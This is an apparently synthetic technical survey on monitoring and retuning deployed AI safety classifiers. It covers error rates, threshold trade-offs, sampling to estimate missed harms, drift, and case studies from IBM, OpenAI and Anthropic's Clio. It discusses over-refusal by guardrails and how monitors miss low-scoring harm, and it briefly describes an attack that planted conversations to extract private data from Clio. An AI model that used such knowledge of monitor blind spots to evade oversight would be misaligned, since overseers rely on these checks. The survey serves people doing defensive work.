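# Monitoring and retuning deployed AI safety classifiers: false refusals, missed harms and drift

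## How a guardrail errs and how its errors are fed back

A guardrail is a component around a language model that passes, blocks or reroutes each request or answer. Companies that offer language models to the public use guardrails to keep the models from helping with things like weapons or fraud. A guardrail is usually a classifier, a program that reads text and outputs a numerical score, which is higher the more the text resembles harmful content. The company that runs it (the operator) sets a threshold, and the system flags every item that scores at or above it. The operator separately decides whether to respond to a flagged item by refusing the request, sending it to a less capable model (a fallback), or putting it in a queue for a person to read.

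Some classifiers have an output layer that produces a probability, which serves as the score. Where the guardrail is a language model that writes a verdict, *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guardrails for local linguistic contexts, takes the score from the probability of the verdict's first token. OpenAI runs a free moderation service for developers that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm, along with a yes-or-no flag. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and "not as an automatic blocking decision". One reason is that a refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful thing it refuses.

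A guardrail can depart from the operator's written policy either by blocking a harmless request, which is a false refusal, or by passing a harmful item, which is leakage. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, point out that a "safe" verdict can be wrong only by missing a harm, and an "unsafe" verdict only by blocking something harmless. Every false refusal is therefore among the flagged items and every leak is among the passed ones, so an operator who reviews only one group learns about only one kind of error.

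### The rates, and a million exchanges

Each item in a day's traffic is either harmful or harmless, and the guardrail either flags it or passes it. This gives four counts: harmful items flagged (true positives, TP), harmful items passed (false negatives, FN), harmless items flagged (false positives, FP) and harmless items passed (true negatives, TN). The rates are ratios of these counts.

- True-positive rate, also called recall: TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful items that the guardrail flags.
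- False-positive rate: FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that it flags.
- Precision: TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that really are harmful.
- Flag rate: (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all traffic that it flags, rightly or wrongly.

The flag rate is the only one of these that an operator gets for free, by counting. The others require someone to establish which items were harmful. If *h* is the harmful share of the traffic, the rates hang together like this:

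flag rate = *h* × true-positive rate + (1 − *h*) × false-positive rate

precision = *h* × true-positive rate / flag rate

In a hypothetical service with 1,000,000 exchanges a day, 0.1% are harmful, and the guardrail has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It blocks 900 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges and misses 100. It also blocks 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless ones. In total it flags 5,895 exchanges, a flag rate of about 0.59%. Only 900 of those are harmful, so precision is about 15%, and the guardrail blocks five or six harmless exchanges for every harmful one.

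A half-percent false-positive rate produces many false alarms when harmless traffic is 999 times the volume of harmful traffic. To raise precision to just 50% in the example, with the true-positive rate still at 90%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, analyzed the same problem in software that detects network break-ins, also with a million records a day. He assumed two intrusions daily, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He concluded that false alarms limit such a system more than missed intrusions do, because a security officer who sees mostly false alarms soon ignores all of them. A guardrail that blocks automatically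 has no such officer, so its false alarms block users' harmless requests.

Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is close to useless here. The example guardrail is 99.5% accurate, and a guardrail that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the word. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a crude keyword filter and ran it on about 1.7 million news comments, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but found only 33% of the toxic comments.

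Now suppose the harmful share of the traffic doubles. The table shows the original example, the same guardrail when the extra harm is of the same kind, and a worse case in which the extra harm is of a new kind that the classifier misses entirely.

| | 0.1% harmful | 0.2% harmful, same kind | 0.2% harmful, half of it a kind the classifier misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms caught | 900 | 1,800 | 900 |
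| Harms leaked | 100 | 200 | 1,100 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked | 4,995 | 4,990 | 4,990 |
| Flag rate | 0.59% | 0.68% | 0.59% |
| Precision | 15% | 27% | 15% |

In the middle column leakage doubles, yet precision improves and the flag rate rises only from 0.59% to 0.68%. An operator who noticed that rise could not tell what caused it, since an increase in the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.59%, with no extra harm, gives the same flag rate. In the last column leakage rises elevenfold and the flag rate does not visibly change. Sandoval and Topcu make the same point about block counts, which exclude any harm the classifier lets through.

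### What moving the threshold does

Fewer items reach a higher threshold, so raising it reduces false refusals and increases leakage. Lowering it does the reverse. Each threshold gives one pair of false-positive and true-positive rates, called an operating point. Plotting these points for all thresholds gives the ROC curve, which describes the classifier as a whole. People often summarize the curve with one number, AUROC, which is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the curve but doesn't change AUROC.

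The trade-off between false positives and misses depends on the classifier. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured it on email, using language models to sort phishing and spam from legitimate messages. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a threshold that appeared to meet this target on a validation set produced a false-positive rate of 4.0% on the test emails and caught 93.8% of the bad ones. A stricter threshold lowered the false-positive rate to 0.8% but caught only 87.5% of the bad emails. The stricter threshold would therefore wrongly flag 32,000 fewer of every million legitimate emails, but miss about six more of every hundred bad ones. These figures won't carry over to chatbot traffic, but every threshold change involves this kind of trade-off.

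The overshoot from 1% to 4% is a warning about how people pick thresholds. Bista and colleagues got the stricter one by a method called conformal calibration. They took 2,000 emails known to be legitimate, scored them, and for each new email *x* computed

*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of the 2,000 that score at least as high as *x*) / 2,001.

The system flags *x* when *p*(*x*) is at most 0.01, meaning that no more than 19 of the 2,000 legitimate emails score at least as high as *x*. As long as later legitimate emails resemble the 2,000 (a condition statisticians call exchangeability), this keeps the false-positive rate at or below 1% on average. The method does not guarantee any particular recall. In a company that screens 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing, even a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.5% would mean roughly 250 more legitimate emails a day for someone to review.

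### Lopsided feedback

To choose an operating point, an operator needs to know the error rates in live traffic, but users rarely report errors. A user who is wrongly refused usually just leaves. *The Refusal Audit*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, describes how no alert fires, the refusal count on the dashboard rises, and the safety team takes the rise for progress. This is one practitioner's description, not a measurement, but *TWGuard* also reports from field deployment that false positives substantially degrade the user experience and raise maintenance costs. Missed harms also tend to go unreported, because the person who sees the harmful output is usually the one who asked for it.

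False refusals are easy to find by reviewing flagged items. In the example, about 85% of the 5,895 flagged items are false refusals, so a reviewer who reads 100 at random will find about 85. Wei and colleagues note that precision is statistically simple to estimate for this reason. Recall is harder to estimate because reviewers must read through what the system let pass.

The passed pile in the example holds 994,105 items, 100 of them harmful, or about one in 10,000. Someone who reads 1,000 of these items at random each day will find no harmful ones on about nine days out of ten. Wei and colleagues aimed to estimate the miss rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence. Doing that at the example's rate would take about 950,000 labels under the standard formula for random sampling, nearly a full day's traffic.

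Scores offer a way out. Missed harms should be more common just under the threshold than far below it, so a reviewer can read more densely there and correct for the uneven reading afterwards. Divide the passed pile into bands by score. If band *b* holds *N_b* of the *N* passed items, and reviewers label *n_b* of them and find *k_b* harmful, then

estimated share of harm among passed items = sum over bands of (*N_b* / *N*) × (*k_b* / *n_b*).

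Suppose the 10,000 passed items nearest the threshold contain 80 of the 100 leaked harms, and reviewers label 1,000 items from this band and 1,000 from everything below it. They should find about eight harms in the upper band, which is enough to study. Without weighting, eight harms in 2,000 labels would give an estimated leakage share of 0.4%, forty times too high. Weighting corrects this by counting each label in the upper band as 10 items, so the eight harms count as 80.

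The other 20 harms lie among some 984,000 low-scoring items, so a sample of 1,000 from that band will include one of them only about once in fifty audits. When it does, the estimate jumps by 984. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many audits is correct, but any single audit will most likely report 80 leaks and miss these 20.

Wei and colleagues found that a good choice of bands saved up to half the labels on their news comments. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), which used a language model to find the topics in paragraphs about firms, compared random sampling with drawing 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands. Over 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the recall estimate fell from 0.034 to 0.014, while that of the precision estimate fell only from 0.045 to 0.036. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance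 Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) also favour the items within each band where the classifier seems likeliest to be wrong, then divide each finding by how much they favoured it. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, their squared error was about nine times smaller than under random sampling. With 50 labels on a breast-cancer set, it was 1.65 times smaller, and on a second set of digits a simpler method without bands did better than theirs. The rarest errors in any of their datasets ran at 0.44%, over forty times as common as the leaks in the example, so the gains will probably be smaller at one in 10,000.

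More fundamentally, the method relies on scores carrying some information about the misses. Sandoval and Topcu report that safety classifiers tend to be confident that the harms they miss are "safe", and in that range the score carries little information. An operator can reduce this risk by always labeling a random sample from the lowest band, and by forming the bands with a second classifier that tends to miss different harms. Wei and colleagues did the latter, using a separately trained language model to score what their keyword filter had passed. A poor second classifier makes the estimate less precise but cannot bias it, because people still supply the labels.

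Harmless examples are also subject to selection bias. An operator who needs confirmed-harmless items to set a threshold will collect those that the system cleared, that an analyst happened to read, or that a customer vouched for. Bista and colleagues warn that none of these is a random sample of harmless traffic. A pool made only of items that the guardrail passes would contain no false refusals.

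### Three ways for the rates to move

Even a perfect audit describes only the period it covers. Later changes can be described as concept drift, which *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Zliobaite and colleagues, 2014) defines as a change over time in the joint distribution of inputs *X* and true labels *y*. The inputs, the share of each label, or the correct label for a given input can change. For a guardrail, it is most useful to classify drift by its source, which can be the traffic, the policy or the underlying model.

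Traffic drifts when different people ask for different things. The doubling of harm in the example is the mildest form of drift because only the harmful share changes. Usually the true-positive and false-positive rates change too. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a guardrail called Jev on several sets of harmful prompts and found that prompts from one well-known set, AdvBench, scored much higher on average than the unsafe prompts in another, XSTest. A threshold that looks highly effective on AdvBench may protect less well on XSTest, and if attackers move from the first style to the second, the true-positive rate will fall even though nobody has changed the system. For harmless traffic, Bista and colleagues show that under conformal calibration the false-positive rate can exceed its target by no more than the total variation distance between the old traffic and the new, which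 is the largest difference in probability that the two assign to any set of items. This bound is not very reassuring, because with a target of 0.5% and a distance of only 1%, the example's 4,995 daily false refusals could become nearly 15,000.

The meaning of harm can also change while the traffic stays the same. In their survey, Gama and colleagues call this real concept drift and give the example of a reader of property news who is looking for a flat. Articles about dwellings are relevant to this reader and articles about holiday homes are not, until the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, when the labels swap. For guardrails, the operator often causes this kind of drift by rewriting the policy. When the new policy takes effect, on a date the operator knows, some decisions that were correct become deviations. Gama and colleagues stress that the distribution of the inputs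 may not change when real concept drift occurs, so methods for handling it typically rely on feedback about whether the predictions were right.

When a company replaces the language model behind a guardrail, a classifier that reads answers receives differently worded ones, and a probe (a small classifier that reads the language model's internal activations) receives different numbers. The new model might also give a competent and dangerous answer to a question that the old one answered uselessly. Replacing the classifier changes the scores too, so the old threshold may no longer fit. OpenAI tells developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation scores, and that policies built on those scores "may need recalibration over time". After any such update, Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the new classifier, collecting fresh harmless examples, scoring them, and recomputing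 the threshold before deployment.

### The loop

Put together, keeping a guardrail in tune is a cycle of eight steps.

1. Log. For each exchange the system records the score, the threshold, the versions of the classifier and the model, and what the user finally received. The last item matters because a filter further down the line can replace an answer that the model's own log shows as delivered.
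2. Sample. The operator draws items from both the flagged and the passed pile, by score, and stores the probability with which it drew each one. Without those probabilities nobody can do the reweighting later.
3. Label. People, or a language model acting as a judge (with errors of its own), compare each sampled item with the written policy and mark the deviations.
4. Group. Analysts sort the deviations by what they have in common, by hand or with clustering software. Forty false refusals that all concern one school chemistry topic call for a different response from forty unrelated ones.
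5. Choose a remedy. The main options are to move the threshold, to add training data, or to rewrite the policy text.
6. Test. The operator reruns a regression set, a fixed collection of graded cases, to check that nothing has become worse, and compares the results on held-out cases with limits that it fixed beforehand (an acceptance gate).
7. Release. Some operators first run the new version on live traffic without acting on its decisions, which is known as shadow deployment.
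8. Watch. The operator follows the flag rate and the sampled error rates of the new version, and the logging starts again.

The survey by Gama and colleagues describes a shorter cycle of predicting, diagnosing and updating. In the diagnosis step, the prediction is compared with the true label once it arrives. Gama and colleagues acknowledge that labels may arrive late or never. For a guardrail, they normally never arrive, which is why sampling and labelling take up so much of the longer list.

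Companies say they work this way. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a "continuous improvement loop" of de-identified real-world data, active learning (selecting for labelling the items that should improve the classifier most), expert annotation and synthetic examples. This is OpenAI's own account, and the document's test results do not show how much the loop changed error rates in live traffic, because they date from the model's release in September 2024 and come from public datasets.

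### Which errors a threshold can fix

Moving the threshold is the easiest of the three remedies. It takes effect at once and needs no training, and the operator can undo it in a minute. It works when the classifier ranks items well but the threshold is in the wrong place, for instance when a new version raises all scores by a similar amount, or when one category is too strict and has its own threshold to loosen. It can also help more than adding components to the guardrail. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* compared a simple input filter with a two-stage design that also reviewed some of the model's answers. When both refused the same share of harmless prompts, the second stage added little, and its benefit did not appear consistently on held-out prompts.

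A threshold cannot separate a harmful item from a harmless one when both receive the same score. If a novelist's question and a poisoner's question both score 0.8, every threshold either flags both or passes both. Rescaling the scores does not help, because equal scores stay equal.

Exact ties are the norm when language models are used as classifiers. In the email experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 returned only 11 distinct scores over the whole corpus, with none between 0.3 and 0.7, so moving the threshold from 0.35 to 0.65 would not have changed any decisions. OpenAI's GPT-4o returned 10. At the first threshold that met the 1% target, its false-positive rate was 0.1%, and its recall dropped from 88.7% to 56.4%. BERT, a much smaller and older language model that Bista and colleagues trained for the task, produced 1,176 distinct scores, and its recall dropped only from 99.6% to 99.5% under the same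 procedure.

Guardrails that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict can be even worse. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) tested one that screens text and images and found that 99.8% of its scores were zero or one. Its benchmark results were competitive at the default threshold, but it kept only about a tenth of its recall when the false-positive rate was held to 1%. Na tested only one reasoning guardrail, so it is unclear how general this result is.

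Separating tied items requires changing their scores. Bista and colleagues had GPT-4o score each email three times with some randomness and averaged the results. Compared with using a single random score, averaging raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and recall from 28.5% to 73.2%, at nearly the same false-positive rate, but it required three model calls per email. The more common remedy is to train a new version on labelled examples of the two kinds of item that the classifier confuses, so that it learns to score them differently. The same remedy applies when a harmless item scores higher than a harmful one, or when a harmful item scores far below any threshold that an operator could tolerate.

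Some errors come from the policy text. The tianpan.co post gives the example of the rule "do not provide medical advice", which does not distinguish a clinician asking about a specific case from a layperson attempting a self-diagnosis. Two careful reviewers may label the same exchange differently under such a rule, and a classifier trained on their labels will reproduce their disagreement. Someone has to decide who should get an answer, and write it down, before new labels are worth collecting.

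## Training data that does not match live traffic: a self-harm detector and OpenAI's moderation model

Even under a clear policy, a classifier makes errors when its training examples differ from the traffic it screens. Zhang and Ren (2025) describe such a case at IBM in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*. They built a self-harm detector from 40,000 Reddit posts, labeling every post from the SuicideWatch forum as self-harm and every post from a forum for teenagers as harmless. On the 10% of posts they held back for testing, the detector caught 96.0% of the self-harm posts and flagged only 1.8% of the harmless ones.

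Zhang and Ren then ran the detector on logs of people using language models, which contain both prompts and answers. Their benchmark was 20,000 items drawn at random from those that five annotators had all labelled the same way. Precision fell from 98.1% on Reddit to 30.2% on the logs, and recall fell from 96.0% to 36.0%. They conclude that false refusals make detectors like this one almost unusable in deployment.

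Their figures support a slightly different reading, that precision collapsed because self-harm was much rarer in the logs. About half of the Reddit test posts were self-harm, while the published rates imply only 89 self-harm items among the 20,000 from the logs. The false-positive rate was lower on the logs than on Reddit, at 0.37% against 1.77%. If the detector had kept its Reddit error rates, it would have raised about 350 false alarms on the logs instead of 74, and precision would have been about 20%. The detector did miss far more of the self-harm, 64% on the logs against 4% on Reddit. Real traffic is probably harder still, since the unanimity rule removed the ambiguous items.

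### Two hypotheses and a retrained detector

The first hypothesis was that text from a language model differs from human text even when it means the same thing. To test this, Zhang and Ren had a paraphrasing model rewrite the Reddit test posts and ran the original detector on the result. The miss rate rose from 4.0% to 30.2%, while the false-positive rate rose only from 1.77% to 1.87%. Machine style may therefore explain the missed harms, but not the false positives.

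To check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, they computed a similarity score for each pair of texts, and more than 98% of pairs scored above 0.8. This check is weak because a paraphrase can lose important content and still score high. In one of their examples, the paraphrase drops the passage in which the writer feels alone and ignored, yet the pair scores 0.91. Some of the new misses may therefore come from lost content.

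The second hypothesis was that people use language models for far more topics than two Reddit forums cover. To test this and reduce the false alarms, Zhang and Ren ran the original detector on the logs and had people check what it flagged. They removed duplicates from the false alarms, checked the rest for diversity and balance, and added them to the training data as a third class, "neutral". In use, the neutral class and the old harmless class both count as "not self-harm". They also tried a two-class version that dropped the teenagers' posts and used only the false alarms as harmless examples. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

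| 20,000 log items, 89 of them self-harm | Original detector | Retrained, three classes | Retrained, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm caught | 32 | 83 | 85 |
| Self-harm missed | 57 | 6 | 4 |
| False alarms | 74 | 18 | 28 |
| Precision | 30.2% | 82.2% | 75.2% |
| Recall | 36.0% | 93.3% | 95.5% |

These gains are large, but Zhang and Ren do not say whether they kept the benchmark separate from the logs they mined for retraining. If the two overlap, the new detector was trained on some of the 74 false alarms, correctly labelled. Overlap would not explain the fall in misses, because the only log items added to the training data were harmless. One would normally expect extra harmless examples to make a detector catch fewer harms, and Zhang and Ren do not explain why theirs caught more.

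The remedy also needs more traffic than a small operator may have. If the three classes were equal in size, the neutral class held about 13,000 false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 0.37%, finding that many would require screening about 3.6 million log items.

On two public benchmarks, the retrained detectors had high accuracy but low precision and recall. Zhang and Ren attribute these results to the benchmarks, which contain few self-harm cases and some doubtful labels. In one item labelled self-harm, a man asks how to encourage his wife to gain weight. Their explanation may be right, but a detector that works well on little besides IBM's logs would produce the same results. IBM has since built the detector into its guardrail system, OneShield, but all the published results come from benchmarks, not from OneShield in live use.

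Another option is to train a classifier for machine-written text from the start. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a small classifier that screens only AI systems' answers for text that encourages or assists suicide. ROOST, which supports open-source safety tools, published the classifier along with the prompt for generating its synthetic data.

### How OpenAI chose what to label in 2022

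OpenAI faced the same mismatch when it built its first moderation model, which scored text for eight categories of harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports how much labelled production traffic helped. It uses AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, for which 1 is perfect and a random classifier scores about the fraction of the data that is harmful. A classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063 for self-harm on production traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised this to 0.086, and then adding 60,000 labelled production examples raised it to 0.621. For hate, the three scores were 0.417, 0.551 and 0.843.

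They also tried to do without production labels by using a training method that pushes a classifier to represent public and production text in the same way. When the classifier had only public labels, this method raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. When it also had labelled production data, the method raised the score only from 0.621 to 0.632, and it slightly lowered the score for hate.

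Labels cost money, so the question was which production items to send to annotators. The procedure ran in repeated rounds of three stages.

1. The team drew a large random batch of production traffic, masked personal information, and scored every item with the latest version of the classifier.
2. It picked items for labelling from this batch in three ways at once. One stream was purely random. Another took random items from among those that scored above a threshold in some category. A third took the items whose scores were closest to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
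3. It pooled the three streams and reweighted the items by certain metadata, in proportion to the square root of the number of items in each group. A group 100 times as large as another therefore got only ten times the weight, which kept a few big groups from filling the whole sample.

Markov and colleagues compared the three-stream method with random sampling by starting two classifiers from the same 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 production items and labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the items chosen by the three-stream method were harmful in some category, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Depending on the category, the method found 10 to 22 times as much harm. Self-harm made up 1.85% of its items and 0.09% of the random ones, or about 37 items versus two in a batch of 2,000. The 22-fold figure, for hateful threats, is rough because only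 0.03% of the random items fell in that category, which would be two items in 6,000. The classifier trained on the three-stream sample also improved more in every category on a fixed set of production items.

### Auditing labels and finding over-learned phrases

Simple agreement with an expert has the same weakness as a measure of annotators that plain accuracy has as a measure of a guardrail. Markov and colleagues instead had expert auditors relabel twenty items in each category, ten that annotators had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier scored above 50%. The first ten show where annotators are too strict, and the second ten show where they overlook harm. With separate results for each category, the team could see which definition an annotator had misunderstood and retrain that person.

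Some wrong labels still reached the training data. To find them, the team periodically split the data in half, trained one model on each half, and had each model score the half it had not seen. They flagged the items where the model disagreed with the existing label. Auditors checked a random sample of these, and if more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the flagged items.

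A classifier can also learn a false pattern from correctly labeled examples. The phrase "all immigrants" appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful, and the classifier learned to flag the phrase even on its own. To find such phrases, Markov and colleagues deleted words or word fragments from training examples one at a time for as long as the score stayed at 0.8 or more. This left the part that drives the decision, and cut examples from 722 characters to 16 on average. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe. The rest, which people reviewed by hand, included stray punctuation and long passages that the model seemed to have memorized.

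Before each release, staff also attacked the model by hand (red-teaming). They found that it gave high hate scores to text containing a "#", probably because much of the hateful training data came from tweets, and that it treated "I hate black cats!" as hate speech. To correct this, the team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in either a demographic group, which makes the sentence hateful, or an object such as "black blanket", which makes it harmless. The classifier then has to learn that neither a group nor an insult is enough on its own to make a sentence hateful. This work produced the 69,000 synthetic examples that raised the hate score from 0.417 to 0.551. The bias shrank but did not disappear, and performance fell when the team added much more synthetic text without checking its labels.

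### From a trained policy to a written one

OpenAI has since replaced the 2022 model, and its developer site now marks the last text-only model as deprecated. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (OpenAI, 2024) introduces a successor that is built on GPT-4o, reads images as well as text, and has two new categories for advice on wrongdoing. Only about 5% of the old model's training data was in languages other than English. On OpenAI's own test in 40 languages, the new model scored 42% higher overall and did better in 98% of the languages.

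English results are more mixed. According to figures OpenAI published in 2026, AUPRC on the public test set released with the 2022 paper rose from 0.737 to 0.875 for violence and from 0.619 to 0.832 for harassment. It barely changed for hate (0.797 to 0.790) and fell from 0.970 to 0.950 for sexual content. The category definitions may have changed in between, so small differences mean little.

The larger change is a classifier that takes the policy as an input. OpenAI's moderation models learn its policy only indirectly, from thousands of labelled examples, so a new policy requires new labels and retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two freely downloadable models that receive a written policy with the text to classify, reason about how the policy applies, and return a verdict. They derive from an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding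 it for matching human experts' judgments. OpenAI reports that it often launches a new model under a strict policy, then adjusts the policy as it learns about the risks in production. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power.

This shortens the loop at the step where the operator chooses a remedy. When the rule against medical advice fails to separate clinicians from laypeople, a policy-reading classifier can apply a rewritten rule to the next request, without the relabeling and retraining that a trained classifier needs. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends running a revised policy on sample content before rollout to find definitions that are too broad, and notes that teams can compare two wordings in production without retraining. It suggests policies of 400 to 600 tokens (a few hundred words), with borderline examples of both allowed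 and prohibited content, and advises against words like "generally". OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces ready-made policies in this form.

An edited policy still needs a test, because the model may not follow it. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail that reads its policy, warns that guardrails often learn to map surface patterns to fixed labels. To counter this, its guardrail was trained on the same item under several edited policies, with the correct label worked out again for each. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which deals with images, an ordinary model scored 4.8 on a measure of adapting to changed policies, and 72.1 after training for that purpose. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gives examples of models that blocked requests because they mentioned a harmful procedure,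 although the criterion in force did not call for blocking them. An operator who edits a policy also has to relabel the regression set wherever the edit changes the right answer, or the test will count correct new decisions as errors.

Accuracy is a further limit. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test that applies several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the verdict is right under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%, against 32.5% for the model the larger one was derived from. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. In an outside test of model outputs, *BELLS-O* (2026), the moderation model caught 87.4% of harmful self-harm items and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard 86.5%, a difference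 well within the margin of error for 100 items. On privacy, which is not among the moderation model's categories, the moderation model caught 46.2% and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard 94.2%. These detection rates don't account for false alarms, so a model that flagged more of everything would also score higher.

### Harms that score low

In OpenAI's 2022 procedure, two of the three streams select only items that the current classifier gives at least a middling score. A harmful request that scores 0.02 can reach an annotator only through the random stream. Markov and colleagues do not give the size of that stream. If it supplied a third of each round's 2,000 labels, it would contain an average of 0.6 self-harm items per round, including those with high scores. The 10- to 22-fold gain therefore measures how well the method finds more of the harm that the classifier already partly detects. The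 audit of annotators also misses low-scoring harm, because its check for overlooked harm uses only items that score above 50%.

Red-teaming avoids this problem because people can try any text, regardless of how the classifier scores it. Some of the synthetic data avoids it too. To produce self-harm examples, the team gave the language model GPT-3 a template with random details about the narrator, the time and the type of text, and told it not to use the phrase "self-harm", so the examples lack the most obvious wording. But both methods find only what somebody thought to look for. Markov and colleagues mention grouping traffic by similarity and sampling from every group, which does not have that limit, but they had not tried it because of the computation it requires.

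The IBM procedure was narrower because people checked only what the detector flagged. None of the 57 self-harm items that the detector missed on the benchmark could have entered the new training data this way.

Policy-reading classifiers do not remove the problem either. They are too slow and expensive to run on everything, so in areas such as biology and self-harm OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers and passes only the content they flag to Safety Reasoner. It tunes the small classifiers for high recall because Safety Reasoner can filter out their false positives. But Safety Reasoner never receives the content they miss, and editing the policy does not change that. If a new policy covers a topic that the small classifiers do not pick up, OpenAI has to retrain them or at least lower their thresholds.

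## Clustering conversations to find a classifier's errors: Anthropic's Clio

An operator can also look for errors by grouping traffic by what people ask for, regardless of the classifier's score. The cost of computation deterred Markov and colleagues from doing this in 2022, but it was low by 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, an Anthropic system in which language models summarize conversations, software groups the summaries, and another model names the groups. They estimate that it costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. Anthropic uses Clio to study what people do with its model, Claude, and to check its own safety classifiers. The company has since renamed it Anthropic Insights (Anthropic, 2026).

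### From conversations to named clusters

A run has five steps.

1. Extract facets. A facet is one attribute of a conversation. Ordinary code computes simple ones, such as the number of turns. For the others a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers a fixed question, such as what the user is asking for overall. The prompt limits the answer to two sentences and tells the model to leave out personal details and all proper nouns.
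2. Embed. Another model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. Cluster. An algorithm called k-means places *k* centers among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats until little changes. Anthropic does not publish *k*, which can run to many thousands, because an attacker could use it to work out how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed.
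4. Name. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries closest to its center that belong to other clusters. It then writes a name and a two-sentence description that fit the cluster but not its neighbors.
5. Build a hierarchy. Claude proposes broader headings, removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to a heading, and renames the headings to match what they received. With *L* levels, each level has about (*n_top* / *n_base*)^(1/(*L* − 1)) times as many clusters as the level below it. For 1,000 base clusters, 10 top headings and three levels, the factor is 0.1, so the middle level has about 100.

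In ordinary runs, analysts see only the cluster names, descriptions and counts. Clio drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts, and a model removes any remaining description that contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, private information appeared in about 10% of the raw text, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. These checks can fail under attack. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted conversations in a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic chats they targeted.

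For safety runs, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check so that its staff can trace a harmful cluster to the accounts whose conversations are in it. Only a small number of authorized employees can see the results.

### Accuracy on conversations with known topics

To test how accurately Clio sorts conversations, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 topics in 15 languages. Clio summarized and clustered them without being given the topics, then matched each cluster to the closest of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful or unethical topics, accuracy was 84%. They attribute some of the difference to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations, and some to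 overlap between the topics.

Because Clio had the correct list of topics for the final match, these figures don't measure how well it discovers topics by itself. Without the list, most of its groupings were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that also covered technology problems. Real conversations also stray from their topic more than conversations written for a test.

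Staff therefore checked 200 real conversations, half random and half flagged by Anthropic's safety tools. The summaries were accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones. Most errors came from long conversations about several topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. In a separate check of 5,904 cluster assignments, an average of 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there.

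### Where concern and flags disagree

To check its classifiers, Anthropic sampled 500,000 conversations from its chat site, Claude.ai, between October 31 and November 13, 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each conversation a concern score from 1 (completely benign) to 5 (needs immediate review). Tamkin and colleagues then compared each cluster's mean concern score with the share of its conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged.

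The correlation between Clio's concern ratings and the classifier's flags was 0.71, so either one accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Clusters where the two disagree are useful for finding the classifier's errors. High concern with few flags suggests missed harm, and low concern with many flags suggests false positives.

The over-flagged clusters included requests for help with résumés and job applications. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that these were flagged because the personal details in a résumé resemble the targeting and tracking of individuals, which Anthropic prohibits. The classifiers also flagged harmless programming questions about security and networking, conversations about choosing a profile picture, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, which consist largely of weapons, attacks and damage.

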